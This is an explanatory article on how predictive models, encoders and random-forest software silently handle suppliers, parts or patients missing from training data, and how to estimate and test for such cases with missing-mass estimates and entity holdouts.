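# Testing predictive models on entities absent from their training data

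## What an unseen entity is and how often one arrives

A predictive model is a program, fitted to past records with known outcomes, that estimates an outcome from facts available beforehand. Hospitals fit such models to admissions, and purchasing departments fit them to orders. Most of the records concern patients or suppliers that appear many times, and much of what the model learns is specific to them. Eventually someone asks for a prediction about a patient or supplier that never appeared in the records. Usually the model returns a number in the same format as any other, and nobody notices that the case was different.

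### Terms, and an invented example

An *entity* is the subject of multiple records, such as a supplier, part, patient or machine. Its *identifier* is the code that names it, such as a supplier number. The code has no meaning by itself, so suppliers 20417 and 20418 need not be any more alike than any other two. *Attributes* are facts about the entity that someone could look up before any outcome, such as its country, material or weight.

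Real purchasing data contain both identifiers and attributes. Camur, Ravi and Saleh (2023), in *Enhancing Supply Chain Resilience*, predicted when ordered products would be ready for pick-up at the suppliers of GE Gas Power, a maker of gas and steam turbines. Two of their ten input fields, the part number and the supplier code, are identifiers. The supplier's country and city and the product's category are attributes. They preferred the code to the supplier's name because companies rename themselves, and the database may record the same Chinese company in Latin letters in one place and in Chinese characters in another. They also expected suppliers in the same area to behave alike, and a prediction for a new supplier must rely mostly on such assumptions about attributes.

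An *unseen entity* is one with no record in the model's training data. Whether an entity is unseen depends on the model and the date. A supplier the company has used for twenty years is unseen if the training data start last spring and it has sold nothing since, or if a new accounting system has given it a new number. A supplier with open orders but no deliveries is also unseen, because an order line without an outcome cannot be used for training. GE's forecasts reach 3 to 12 months ahead, so the first outcome from a new supplier may come most of a year after the first order.

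A *silent failure* is a wrong or unfounded prediction returned in the normal format, with no error, warning or flag. The definition includes unfounded predictions because a guess about a new supplier can turn out right by luck, even though the buyer had no good grounds for relying on it.

The following example and its figures are invented. A manufacturer uses a model to predict how many days late each purchase-order line will arrive. Each line covers one part from one supplier, with a quantity and a promised date. The training data contain 50,000 lines, 2,000 a month over 25 months, from 400 suppliers and for 6,000 parts. The average supplier has 125 lines and the average part has about eight, but the lines are spread very unevenly. Sixty suppliers and 2,000 parts occur only once.

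### Rare entities, blank fields and odd orders

The sixty suppliers with a single line are rare but not unseen, because the model has one outcome for each of them, though that is a poor basis for a prediction. The term *cold start* covers prediction for entities with either no outcome history or almost none, and the remedies overlap. A count of the identifier's records in the training data distinguishes the two cases, since an unseen entity has zero.

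A missing value is a blank field. In the GE data, the delivery time agreed in the contract was blank in roughly half of the rows, partly because suppliers were reluctant to report it. A supplier with that field blank still has all its past deliveries on file, whereas the first order from a new supplier may have every field filled in.

The two get confused because some fields are computed from an entity's history, so they are necessarily blank for a new entity. *UME* (2026) describes a model of delivery times that has to work in cities where the service has not yet launched. Some of its inputs record recent activity, such as how many orders an area received in the past ten minutes, and these are "structurally missing" in a new city. Blanks are usually filled in with an average, but that would give the new city the recent activity of an average mature city, and the record would no longer show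 that the city is new.

A known entity can also have unusual attribute values. Suppose a supplier with a history of 900 lines of small steel brackets receives an order for a four-tonne casting. The identifier is familiar, but the weight is far outside the supplier's past range. A range check on weight would catch this order. It would miss a first order of ordinary brackets from a new supplier, because every attribute of that order is normal. A company that wants to catch both kinds of order needs to check for new identifiers as well as unusual values.

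### Estimating the share of unseen entities

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next record the manufacturer's model receives belongs to an unseen entity, such as a supplier or part absent from its training data. The 50,000 training lines contain no unseen suppliers, by definition, so a frequency count would put this probability at zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against assuming that the missing mass is zero.

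A better estimate goes back to the 1940s. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of the sample made up of elements that appear exactly once, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) puts it in words:

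missing mass ≈ (entities seen exactly once) ÷ (number of records)

For suppliers this gives 60 ÷ 50,000, or 0.12% of future lines, and for parts 2,000 ÷ 50,000, or 4%. At 2,000 lines a month, the manufacturer should expect two or three lines from unseen suppliers and about 80 with unseen parts.

The entities already in the data can be used to measure how often entities outside it arrive. If one line is removed from the 50,000, its part is absent from the other 49,999 only when that part occurs exactly once in the full data. The share of lines whose part occurs only once is therefore the share that would have been surprises, given all the other lines.

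If entity *j* accounts for a share *p<sub>j</sub>* of all records, the probability that it is absent from *n* − 1 independent records and then appears in the next is *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The sum over all entities is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 records. The expected number of entities seen exactly once in *n* records is *n* times that sum. Dividing the number of entities seen once by *n* therefore gives an estimate that is right on average for *n* − 1 records, and its bias for all *n* records is tiny.

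*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's expected squared error, for the least favourable distribution, between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*. With 50,000 records, that is a typical error of at most about 0.35 percentage points. This hardly matters for parts, estimated at 4%, but it is about three times the 0.12% estimate for suppliers. The real error is probably much smaller than the worst case, but the bound alone does not rule out a true supplier rate several times higher than the estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* explains that no estimator can estimate the missing mass accurately in relative terms for every possible distribution, so a different formula would not remove this uncertainty.

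The 4% is also a total for all unseen parts. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that existing results on missing mass cover only this total, not the probability of any single unseen outcome. The manufacturer can plan for 80 lines a month with unfamiliar parts, but it can't tell from the estimate whether they will be 80 different parts or one new part ordered 80 times.

### Counting arrivals month by month

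All of this assumes that the records are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Purchasing records meet neither condition, because companies take on new suppliers, engineers release new parts, and orders for a new part keep coming once it is in production.

When new entities keep arriving and then stay, the Good–Turing estimate is too low. As an extreme case, suppose the manufacturer takes on one new supplier every month and immediately places ten lines with it. No supplier then occurs exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Yet every month ten lines, 0.5% of the total, come from a supplier that was absent when last month's model was trained. The estimate misses them because it sets aside one record at a time and compares it with all the others, including the new supplier's other nine lines. Some of those lines came later, and a forecaster has only the past. In real data the error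 is smaller but in the same direction.

Counting directly avoids the problem and needs only the dates already on file. The manufacturer freezes its list of part numbers at the end of some month, say month 18, and calculates the share of month 19's lines whose part number is missing from the list. It repeats this each month against the same list, for as long as it normally leaves a model in service before retraining it. Suppose that, out of 2,000 lines a month, it finds 120 with missing part numbers in the first month, 150 in the second and 170 in the third. The share rises from 6% to 8.5% and averages 7.3% over the quarter, against a Good–Turing estimate of 4%. It rises because parts that were new in month 19 are still absent from the frozen list when the manufacturer orders them again.

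The count should include every line for an unseen part, not only the first, because the model has no training data on that part until someone retrains it. An entity belongs on the frozen list only if at least one of its outcomes had arrived by the cutoff. Early cutoffs exaggerate the count because nearly everything looks new in the first months of any data set, so it is better to repeat the exercise at several late cutoffs and compare. A jump in one month may turn out to be a renumbering of old suppliers, which still matters because a model that relies on the codes will treat those suppliers as new. Once the model is in service, the same count becomes part of routine monitoring.

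### Why the average error barely moves

A company that measures its model by average error could run for years without noticing any of this. Let *p* be the share of lines that involve an unseen entity. Then

overall error = (1 − *p*) × error on seen entities + *p* × error on unseen entities

Suppose the model's average error is 3 days for parts in its training data and 6 days for parts outside it. With *p* at 4%, the overall error is 0.96 × 3 + 0.04 × 6 = 3.12 days. The error is twice as large for unseen parts, but this raises the overall error by only 0.12 days. With *p* at 7.3%, the higher share from the monthly count, the overall error would be 3.22 days.

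The shift equals *p* times the difference between the two errors, so when *p* is small, even a large difference has little effect on the overall error. At 4%, the average miss on unseen parts would have to reach 28 days to raise the overall figure by one day. For unseen suppliers, at 0.12%, a doubled error adds less than 0.004 days. Many studies instead report the root mean squared error, which weights large misses more heavily. The formula then applies to the squares of the errors. At 4%, root mean squared errors of 3 and 6 days give a combined figure of 3.17 days, which is hardly more noticeable.

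Chance variation makes it even harder. If individual misses have a standard deviation of 4 days, the average over one month's 2,000 lines has a standard error of about 0.09 days, so a rise of 0.12 is about what an ordinary bad month would produce. A buyer who spends the week bringing new parts into production faces an error of 6 days, so the dashboard's 3.12 is wrong for that buyer. Reporting the error separately for seen and unseen entities would reveal the difference, provided that the test contains enough unseen entities to measure it.

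### What supplier-delay research has tested

Research on predicting late deliveries from suppliers is fairly new. In *What if?*, Wyrembek, Baryannis and Brintrup (2024) count *Supply chain data analytics for predicting supplier disruptions*, by Brintrup, Pak, Ratiney and colleagues (2020), among the earliest applications of machine learning in supply chain management. In *Investigating the Potential of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, Gabellini, Regattieri and colleagues (2025) list eight earlier studies, from 2019 to 2024. Five predict whether a delivery will be late, and three predict by how many days. The listed performance measures are accuracy, mean absolute error and similar metrics, all calculated over all test cases together.

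None of the recent studies described below reports a separate error for suppliers absent from the training data, and their designs mostly rule it out. The GE study, by Camur and colleagues, is the closest to the invented example. It used 80% of its 27,729 rows for training and the rest for testing, and mentions no step to keep all of a supplier's rows in the same set, so most suppliers in the test set were presumably also in the training data. The supplier code ranked among the three most important inputs in both of the study's best models. This is a reason to expect larger errors for a new supplier, whose code was not in the training data, but the published errors don't measure how much larger.

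Other studies left out new and rare entities from the start. Gabellini, Civolani and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Predict Supply Chain Delivery Delay Risk*, worked with an Italian automotive company that buys some 10,000 components from more than 600 suppliers. They kept only components with at least 30 recorded deliveries, which left 134 components from 24 suppliers, and fitted a separate model to each. This was a sensible way to get enough data per model, but it left about 99% of the components without one, so the median error of 4.1 days applies only to the well-documented few. The 2025 study by Gabellini and colleagues covered 122 components from 30 suppliers and predicted each component's deliveries only from its own earlier deliveries. Both studies tested on later dates than they trained on, which is a fair test of forecasting for known components, but a component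 with no past deliveries would have given the models no input.

Wyrembek and colleagues covered a wider range of suppliers, with 77,526 maritime engineering orders placed with 268 firms. They wanted to estimate how buying decisions affect delays, and they tuned their models with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows into five parts without regard to supplier. A shared test set might have encouraged stricter testing, but Xu, Long and Brintrup (2025) observe in *SynDelay* that the field has no common benchmark for delivery delay. They offer a synthetic data set of 155,488 retail deliveries as one. Their baseline results use a *row split*, which assigns records to training and test sets at random, so most test entities also occur in training. An entity holdout keeps every record of the chosen entities out of training, so it would measure how well a model predicts for unseen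 entities, which a row split does not.

The most recent of these studies, *Process-Aware Procurement Lead Time Prediction for Shipyard Delay Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), predicted how long outside fabricators would take to return 106,403 pipe spools (prefabricated sections of piping) to a South Korean shipyard. The model was trained on 70% of the spools and tested on 20%, with an average error of under five days. The fabricators recur across these records, but the spools do not, because the yard orders each one only once. No test spool was in the training data, but the split did not keep any fabricator out of it, so the study was not set up to test on unseen entities. Lee and colleagues list performance under "heterogeneous suppliers" among the things that still need validation.

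## What software does with an identifier it has never seen

Most predictive models work on numbers, so software must first convert a label such as a supplier code into numbers, a step called *encoding*. The encoder builds its list of codes from the training data. When it receives a code that isn't on the list, it either stops or substitutes something else, and the substitute affects the model's prediction.

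Three invented suppliers, A, B and C, have equal numbers of lines in a manufacturer's training data. Their deliveries arrive on average 2, 4 and 10 days late, so the overall mean is 5.33 days. The model's only input is the supplier code, so it predicts each supplier's own average. The manufacturer then places a first order with supplier D, which has no training lines. Without further information, the overall mean is a sensible guess for D, but few of the usual methods reliably produce it.

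### One column per supplier

One-hot encoding gives each supplier a column, with a 1 on that supplier's lines and a 0 on all others. A linear model multiplies each column by a fitted weight and adds the results to a constant, the intercept. D has no column because it wasn't in the training data. By default, *OneHotEncoder* in the widely used Python library scikit-learn raises an error for such a code, so the model makes no prediction. If the user chooses the setting "ignore", the encoder puts a 0 in every supplier column.

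A row of zeros leaves only the intercept, so D's prediction depends on how the model is set up. Suppose all three known suppliers have columns and equal numbers of lines, and the fitting method pulls the weights towards zero, as ridge regression does. The intercept is then 5.33, the overall mean, and the model predicts that value for D. A modeller might also leave out the intercept without making predictions for known suppliers worse, because each has its own weight. The model then predicts that D will be 0 days late, or exactly on time.

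Many modellers keep the intercept and drop one of the columns instead. The three columns always add up to 1, so one is redundant, and in an ordinary regression this redundancy leaves the weights undetermined. If the modeller drops A's column, A's rows are all zeros, so the intercept is A's average, 2 days, and the weights for B and C are +2 and +8. D's row is also all zeros, so the model predicts 2 days for D, the same as for A, the most punctual supplier in the data. If the modeller had dropped C's column, the prediction for D would have been 10 days.

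The encoder can also recover the code from the columns. For an unknown code, scikit-learn returns an empty value if every category has a column, but returns the dropped category if one column has been dropped. In the second case, an auditor who decoded the model's inputs would find D's order listed under A. The library writes a warning to the program's log when it fills in zeros after a column has been dropped, but the buyer is unlikely to look there.

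Another setting groups rare codes into a shared column and puts unknown codes there too. If the manufacturer grouped its sixty single-line suppliers this way, D's prediction would be based on their sixty deliveries. These rarely used suppliers are probably a better comparison for a new supplier than A alone.

The one-hot encoder in the add-on library category_encoders has the opposite default, returning zeros for an unknown code instead of raising an error. It can also add a column that marks unknown codes, but if every training line has a known code, that column contains only zeros during training, so a linear model has no data from which to estimate the column's weight. The column records that D is new, which is useful for a later check but doesn't improve the prediction.

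### Integer codes

A more compact method numbers the suppliers, so A becomes 0, B becomes 1 and C becomes 2. OrdinalEncoder, scikit-learn's encoder for this, also stops at an unknown code by default, according to a copy of its settings on OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning experiments. To make it continue, the user has to choose a substitute for the unknown code. One scikit-learn example, which compares several encoders, uses −1. Another, *Categorical Feature Support in Gradient Boosting*, uses the marker for a missing value.

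A linear model fits the line 1.33 + 4 × code to the three suppliers. At D's code of −1 it predicts −2.67, or delivery almost three days early, although none of the three suppliers is early on average. The line was never meaningful, because the order of the codes is arbitrary.

Integer codes are more common in decision trees. A decision tree sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts the average outcome of the training records that ended up in the same group. For an integer column, each question is whether the code is below some threshold. Every useful threshold separates codes that occurred in training, so it lies above the lowest of them, which is 0. D, coded −1, therefore always falls on the same side as A, coded 0, and gets A's prediction of 2 days. In a model with more inputs, D would get the same prediction as A for the same part and quantity.

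Some users skip the encoder and enter the supplier number as an ordinary number. LightGBM is a library that combines many small decision trees, and its documentation page *Advanced Topics* recommends treating a column as numeric when it has very many categories. If the manufacturer issues supplier numbers in order, D has the highest number, and the model groups D with the most recently registered suppliers. That might be a reasonable group, but only because the numbers happen to follow the order in which suppliers joined.

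A worse mistake is to rebuild the numbering from each new file. Suppose this month's file contains orders from only A, C and D. Fresh numbering makes A 0, C 1 and D 2. The model then gives C the prediction for B, 4 days, and gives D, a new supplier, the prediction for C, 10 days. C's prediction is now wrong even though C has a long history. LightGBM prevents this for columns marked as categories in the Python library pandas, because it matches their values to the training categories before converting them to integers.

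### Averages in place of codes

Target encoding replaces each supplier's code with that supplier's average outcome in the training data, usually pulled somewhat towards the overall mean. D has no average, so scikit-learn's *TargetEncoder* gives it the overall mean, 5.33. category_encoders' *Target Encoder* does the same by default, but the user can supply a different number or a function that calculates one.

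The encoded 5.33 is an input to another model, whose prediction may differ from it. A linear model that uses the supplier averages unchanged would predict 5.33 days for D. A decision tree might place its thresholds halfway between the training values, at 3 and 7. D's 5.33 falls between them, as B's value does, so the tree would predict 4 days for D.

The overall mean is also an average over order lines, so large suppliers dominate it. If C had ten times as many lines as A or B, the mean would rise to 106 ÷ 12, or 8.83 days. That mean mostly reflects C's deliveries, and there is no particular reason to expect a small new supplier to resemble the largest one. The encoding also gives D the same value as an established supplier whose 900 deliveries average 5.33 days late, so the model cannot use that column to distinguish them.

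### Hashing

Hashing needs no list of suppliers. A fixed formula turns any code into a slot number between 1 and some maximum, and each slot has its own column. Since the formula works on any text, it handles every code the same way, seen or unseen, and there is no natural point at which to raise an error.

D's prediction depends on which slot the formula assigns it. If D shares a slot with C, the model predicts 10 days and will keep doing so until someone retrains it, because the same code always goes to the same slot. If no code in the training data used D's slot, that column was zero throughout training, and the prediction is much the same as for a row of zeros.

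With *m* slots and 400 known suppliers, the probability that a new supplier lands in an occupied slot is 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)<sup>400</sup>, which is 79% for 256 slots and 9% for 4,096. Adding slots reduces the number of shared predictions, but the model has still learned nothing about D.

### Learned vectors

Neural networks usually represent each entity by an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that starts at random values and changes during training. Suppose the embedding is a single number and the network adds it to 5.33. Training would move the numbers for A, B and C to about −3.33, −1.33 and +4.67. D has no trained number. Unless the developers deliberately trained an embedding for unknown codes, looking up D either fails with an error or returns a starting value that training never changed, depending on the program. A starting value of 0.8 gives a prediction of 6.13 days and −0.8 gives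 4.53, but neither prediction uses any information about D.

Csaky (2023), in *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches*, measured the effect of an untrained embedding in a neuroscience experiment. Fifteen people viewed each of 118 images 30 times while a scanner recorded their brains' magnetic fields through 306 channels. A neural network then had to identify the image from about one second of the recording. Random guessing would be correct 0.85% of the time. Brain signals differ greatly between people, so Csaky gave the network an embedding of ten numbers for each person along with the recording.

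On new recordings from people in the training data, the network identified 38% of the images. To test it on people it had not seen, Csaky left each person out of training in turn and gave that person a random embedding. Accuracy fell to 5%, which is still about six times the chance level, so the network had learned something that carries over from one person to another.

The random vector only partly explains the low accuracy on new people. A network trained without embeddings identified about 14% of the images for known people and 5% for new people, so new people are hard to decode even for a model that never used an identifier. The embedding raised accuracy by 24 percentage points for known people but did not raise it for new people. A test on known people alone would not have shown that the gain was limited to them.

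Using zeros instead of random numbers for an embedding can still greatly reduce accuracy. When Csaky replaced the embeddings of people in the training data with zeros, accuracy dropped from 38% to 10%. Shuffling the embeddings also gave 10%. Both results are below the 14% of the network that had none, which suggests that the rest of the network had come to depend on the embeddings. When Csaky gave one person another person's embedding, accuracy usually fell to less than a third of its original level. The situation is similar when a new supplier shares a hashing slot with an old one.

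These percentages show how large the loss can be when a model relies heavily on its identifiers, as the GE models did on the supplier code. They come from fifteen people and an image-recognition task, so they aren't an estimate of how much a supplier model would lose.

### How a tree splits a list of suppliers

Some tree programs need no encoder because they can split the supplier codes directly into two groups. The tree might send A and B to the left branch and C to the right. The program looks for the split with the smallest squared error when it uses each group's mean as the prediction.

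There are 2<sup>*Q*−1</sup> − 1 ways to divide *Q* suppliers into two groups. That is 3 ways for 3 suppliers and about 10<sup>120</sup> for 400, which is too many to check. *Random Forests, Decision Trees, and Categorical Predictors* (Au, 2017) describes the standard shortcut, which goes back to a 1958 procedure by Walter Fisher. The program sorts the suppliers by average outcome and only considers cutting the sorted list at one point. For 400 suppliers this leaves 399 cuts, which always include the best division for squared error.

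In the example, the sorted averages are 2, 4 and 10. If A stands alone, the other two have a mean of 7 and each differs from it by 3, so the squared errors add up to 18. If C stands alone, the other two have a mean of 3 and each differs from it by 1, so the squared errors add up to 2. The remaining division, with B alone, would give 32. The program therefore sends A and B left, with a prediction of 3 days, and C right, with a prediction of 10 days. Because the averages are sorted, the left branch always has the lower prediction.

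The rule lists A, B and C but not D. Statisticians call a category's possible values its *levels*, and Au named this gap the *absent levels* problem. He studied it in random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data.

### Why zero sent new entities to the low branch

Au traced the behaviour of Leo Breiman and Adele Cutler's original random forest code and of the randomForest package for the statistical language R. To sort the suppliers, both programs calculated an average for each one, and they used 0 for any supplier with no training records at that point in the tree.

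This did not affect training, since a supplier without records adds nothing to the squared error, but it did affect predictions. All the lateness figures in the example are positive, so any cut between supplier averages is above 0. D's invented average of 0 falls below the cut, so D goes left, where the prediction is 3 days, 2.33 days below the overall mean. If the tree then separates A from B, D goes left again and ends up with A, at 2 days. The programs in effect treated D as a supplier that always delivers on time, and each further split on the supplier code moved it closer to the best supplier in the data.

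The direction depends on how the manufacturer recorded the outcome. If it measured days of margin, with late deliveries as negative numbers, all the averages would be negative and 0 would be the highest value. D would go right, to the group with the higher prediction, which is again the more punctual one.

Au notes in a footnote that, from version 4.6-9 onwards, the R package subtracts the overall mean from the outcomes before growing the trees and adds it back at the end. A filled-in 0 then stands for an average supplier rather than a perfect one, so an unseen supplier no longer always takes the low branch. D's result depends on where the program puts the cut, because the overall mean of 5.33 lies between B's 4 and C's 10. If the cut is at B's average, as in Au's formulas, D goes right and gets 10 days. If it is halfway, at 7, D goes left and gets 3 days. Both cuts send A, B and C the same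 way.

In R, a category column carries a list of its permitted levels. The R package's prediction function stops with an error if the new data contain a level that was not on the list in training, but it gives no error if the code is on the list and merely has no training records. This can easily happen in testing, because R keeps the full list when someone loads all the data and then splits the table into training and test sets. A model might therefore run without error in testing, then stop with one when the data include a supplier that is not on the list.

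### When the outcome is a category

The same programs can predict a category, such as "late" or "on time", instead of a number. When there are two outcomes and more than ten suppliers, the R package sorts the suppliers by their share of the first outcome, and again fills in 0 for an absent level. D therefore goes to the branch where the first outcome is less common. If "late" is listed first, the prediction for D leans towards "on time". Listing "on time" first reverses the bias, even with the same data.

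With fewer suppliers, the package checks every possible division, and another accident decides where D goes. It writes each division as a binary number, with a 1 for every supplier that goes left and a 0 for every one that goes right. It tries these numbers in increasing order and replaces its current choice only when another division scores strictly better. D's digit doesn't affect the score, so when two divisions differ only in that digit, the package tries the one with a 0 first and never replaces it with the other. D therefore always goes right. The last supplier on the list always goes right too, so which suppliers D joins depends on the order of the list.

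When there are more than two outcomes and many suppliers, the package tries random ways of dividing them, so a supplier absent from the data is equally likely to go left or right. Au found it hard to say whether this causes any systematic bias.

### Known suppliers can be absent too

Some trees in a forest can be trained without a given supplier, even if the training data include it. Each tree is trained on a resample that leaves out about 37% of the original lines. Sixty of the manufacturer's suppliers have only one line, so each of them is missing from more than a third of the resamples.

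Earlier splits in a decision tree can also leave a branch with no training data for a known identifier. If a supplier's 900 training orders are all for small steel brackets, none of them reach the branch for parts over a tonne. The supplier's first order for a four-tonne casting goes down that branch, where any later split on the supplier code treats the supplier as absent from the training data.

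### Seven treatments compared

Au compared seven ways to handle an absent level. Two, always left and always right, reproduce the faulty behaviour and are included only for comparison. The following table shows what each of the seven does with D at the single split between {A, B} and {C}.

| Treatment | What happens to D | Prediction for D |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Goes to the low branch | 3 days |
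| Right | Goes to the high branch | 10 days |
| Stop | Gets the mean of all lines that reached the split | 5.33 days |
| Majority | Goes to the branch with more training lines | 3 days |
| Random | Goes to one branch by chance, in proportion to its training lines | 3 days in two-thirds of trees, 10 in the rest; 5.33 on average |
| Distribution-based imputation | Goes down both branches, and the tree averages the results in proportion to training lines | 5.33 days |
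| One-hot | Answers "no" to the question "is it C?" | 3 days |

Stopping, choosing a branch at random and going down both branches all average 5.33 here, but they differ in a larger tree. If D stops, its prediction can't use any later splits, such as those on the weight of the part or the size of the order. The other two treatments send D further down the tree, where those splits can still affect its prediction.

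Au also discusses surrogate splits but doesn't test them. A surrogate split uses another input that divides the training data in nearly the same way, so if C were the only supplier in its country, the tree could split on country instead. This suits a new supplier well, because its country is known. But each split in a random forest considers only a few randomly chosen inputs, which may not include a good substitute. Searching for surrogates in every tree is also slow.

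### Results on three data sets

Au tested the seven treatments on three public data sets, none of them about purchasing. He repeated each test 1,000 times with different random numbers, and predicted each record using only the trees whose training resample excluded it.

The first set contains 159 cars from 1985, and the task is to predict price from 25 inputs, including the make, which has 18 levels. All prices are positive, so the older versions of the R package would always send an absent level left. Always going left gave a root mean squared error 6.2% higher than the best of four remedies borrowed from missing-data methods (stop, majority, random and distribution-based imputation), and one-hot encoding was 2.2% worse than the best. Of the four, distribution-based imputation, which goes down both branches, did best and stopping did worst. Always going right appeared to do very well, but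 Au attributes this to coincidence, because it tends to predict too high and that happened to help on this set.

The 6.2% gap is striking because absent levels were uncommon. For the median car, they occurred in only 4.3% of the trees that predicted it. The average over all cars therefore includes many predictions that the treatments hardly changed, and the effect on a car of a rare make could be much larger.

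The second data set comes closer to the case of a truly new entity. It records how 424 members of the United States House of Representatives voted in June 2016 on a bill about Puerto Rico's debt. The inputs are party, state and two measures of ideology. Seven members were the only representatives of their states, so a resample that left out one of them also left out the state. For these seven, an absent level came up in more than 96% of the trees. The package's rule of always going left pushed predictions towards "Yes" only because "Yes" was second in the list of outcomes.

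The area under the ROC curve was 1.5% lower with this rule than with the best remedy, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 3.7% lower. Both are standard measures of how well a model ranks cases. The majority treatment was slightly ahead on the ROC measure, and the random treatment was clearly ahead on precision and recall. These figures again cover all 424 members, not just the seven.

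The third set has 72 Pittsburgh bridges, which the model had to sort into seven types. One input, location, has 46 levels, so on average an absent level came up in more than half of the trees. The faulty rules still did little harm. On log loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the truth, always going left was 0.7% worse than the best remedy and always going right was 1.9% worse. One-hot encoding was 4.5% worse. The majority or random treatment was the best of the four missing-data remedies in 999 of the 1,000 runs.

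Au concludes that no remedy was best on every data set but that all of them beat the faulty rules. The bridge results don't support the second claim, because one-hot encoding did worse there than always going left or always going right. He recommends that software adopt the random treatment for the time being, because it was competitive in all three tests and is easy to program. Three small data sets are limited evidence for choosing a remedy, and a treatment that suits bridges may not suit suppliers. The stronger argument against the faulty rules is how they work, since nobody would deliberately base a prediction on the order of a list.

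When Au wrote, scikit-learn's random forests required users to encode categories first. He warned that splitting directly on categories would bring the absent levels problem into that library too. In July 2026 a developer added such splits to scikit-learn's decision trees and random forests. The library's *Version 1.10* lists a fix involving categorical inputs in both. Anyone who moves from encoded columns to direct splits should check how the new trees handle an unknown code.

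### Treating a new supplier as a blank

Gradient boosting builds a sequence of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Several current gradient boosting programs treat an unseen code as a missing value, including LightGBM, the histogram-based boosting models in scikit-learn, and the boosting model in the machine-learning platform H2O (described on H2O's documentation page *Missing Values*).

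The prediction for D depends on whether the training data contained blanks in the supplier column. If it did, the scikit-learn and H2O programs learned at each split which branch suited the blanks best, and they send D down the same branch. Suppose the manufacturer's clerks leave the supplier field empty on emergency purchases, which arrive 12 days late on average. The tree would send blanks right, together with C, and the prediction for D would be more than 10 days. According to H2O's page, the program treats blanks as informative because a value may be missing for a reason. In this example the reason is an emergency, which doesn't apply to D's first order.

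If the supplier field was always filled in during training, both programs send D to the branch with more training records. In the example that is {A, B}, and D gets 3 days. This matches the old error only because two of the three suppliers are fairly punctual. If the averages were 2, 8 and 10 days, the best division would put the two late suppliers together, and D would get 9 days against an overall mean of 6.67. The majority rule has no fixed bias towards high or low predictions, but its prediction in a particular tree can be some way from the mean.

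The boosting models in scikit-learn also allow at most 255 different values in a category column. The manufacturer has 400 suppliers and 6,000 parts, so it would have to group the codes or encode them another way, and how D is handled would then depend on the encoder.

### Present defaults

The next table lists the default behavior for an unseen code, according to current documentation. "Silent" means the documentation describes a normal result and mentions no error or warning. Feature-engine is another Python library for preparing data.

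| Software | Version documented | Default for an unseen code | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, OneHotEncoder | 1.6 or later | Stops | Error |
| scikit-learn, OrdinalEncoder | 1.1 or later | Stops | Error |
| scikit-learn, TargetEncoder | 1.9 | Overall mean | Silent |
| scikit-learn, histogram-based boosting | Main code, mid-2026 | Treated as missing | Silent |
| category_encoders, OneHotEncoder | No version given | Zeros in every column | Silent |
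| category_encoders, TargetEncoder | No version given | Overall mean | Silent |
| Feature-engine, encoder that uses averages | 1.7 | Marked as missing | Warning |
| LightGBM | 4.7.0 | Treated as missing | Silent |
| H2O, gradient boosting | No version given | Treated as missing | Silent |

Defaults differ even within scikit-learn, so a team that replaces one-hot encoding with target encoding to save memory no longer gets the error that used to reveal new suppliers. XGBoost and CatBoost, two other popular boosting libraries, can accept categories directly. Defaults change between versions, and a program may print a warning that its documentation doesn't mention. The quickest way to find out what an installed version does is to run a prediction with an invented supplier code.

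An error is the safest default, but it is inconvenient in daily use. If the manufacturer submits a month's lines as one batch, about 80 of them will have unseen parts, and just one is enough to make the encoder reject the whole batch. The developer on duty will be tempted to change the setting to "ignore", which lets the batch run but gives every new part a row of zeros. Comparing each code with the training list before encoding avoids this choice. The program can then process the whole batch and still record which lines had an unseen part or supplier.

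## Holding out whole entities

An ordinary test rarely triggers the defaults described above. Suppose the manufacturer sets aside a random fifth of its 50,000 lines for testing. A supplier with 125 lines will have about 25 in the test set and 100 in training. A supplier is unseen only if all its lines land in the test set, which in practice happens only to suppliers with one or two lines. About twelve of the sixty single-line suppliers will land there. So roughly a dozen of the 10,000 test lines come from unseen suppliers, and the reported error almost entirely reflects performance on known ones.

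An entity holdout avoids this by keeping whole suppliers out of training, but a few details decide whether its result applies to new entities.

### Why recognising the entity raises the score

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, describe an imaginary test that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten recordings. With a row split, the model trains on most of the recordings from each person it is tested on. Nobody else walks at 0.4 metres per second, so the model can learn that this speed means "healthy", and its accuracy is 100%. If the test leaves out a whole person instead, the model will misclassify the slow healthy person and the fast patient. Saeb and colleagues put its accuracy at roughly 50%,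 the level of chance.

The model in this example received only a speed, with no identifier. Deleting the supplier code from the manufacturer's data would therefore not make it safe to split the data by row. Country, city, currency and usual order size may together fit only one supplier, and a flexible model can learn how late orders with that combination tend to be.

A model's error can be much lower on entities it has seen in training. Suppose suppliers' average lateness varies around the overall mean with a standard deviation of 4 days, and the lateness of each supplier's order lines varies around that supplier's average with a standard deviation of 3 days. A model that has learned every supplier's average has a root mean squared error of 3 days on known suppliers. For a new supplier with no informative attributes, the best it can do is predict the overall mean, which gives an error of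 √(4² + 3²) = 5 days. A row split would therefore give an error of 3 days, which is correct for orders from known suppliers, while an entity holdout would give 5 days, which is correct for orders from new ones.

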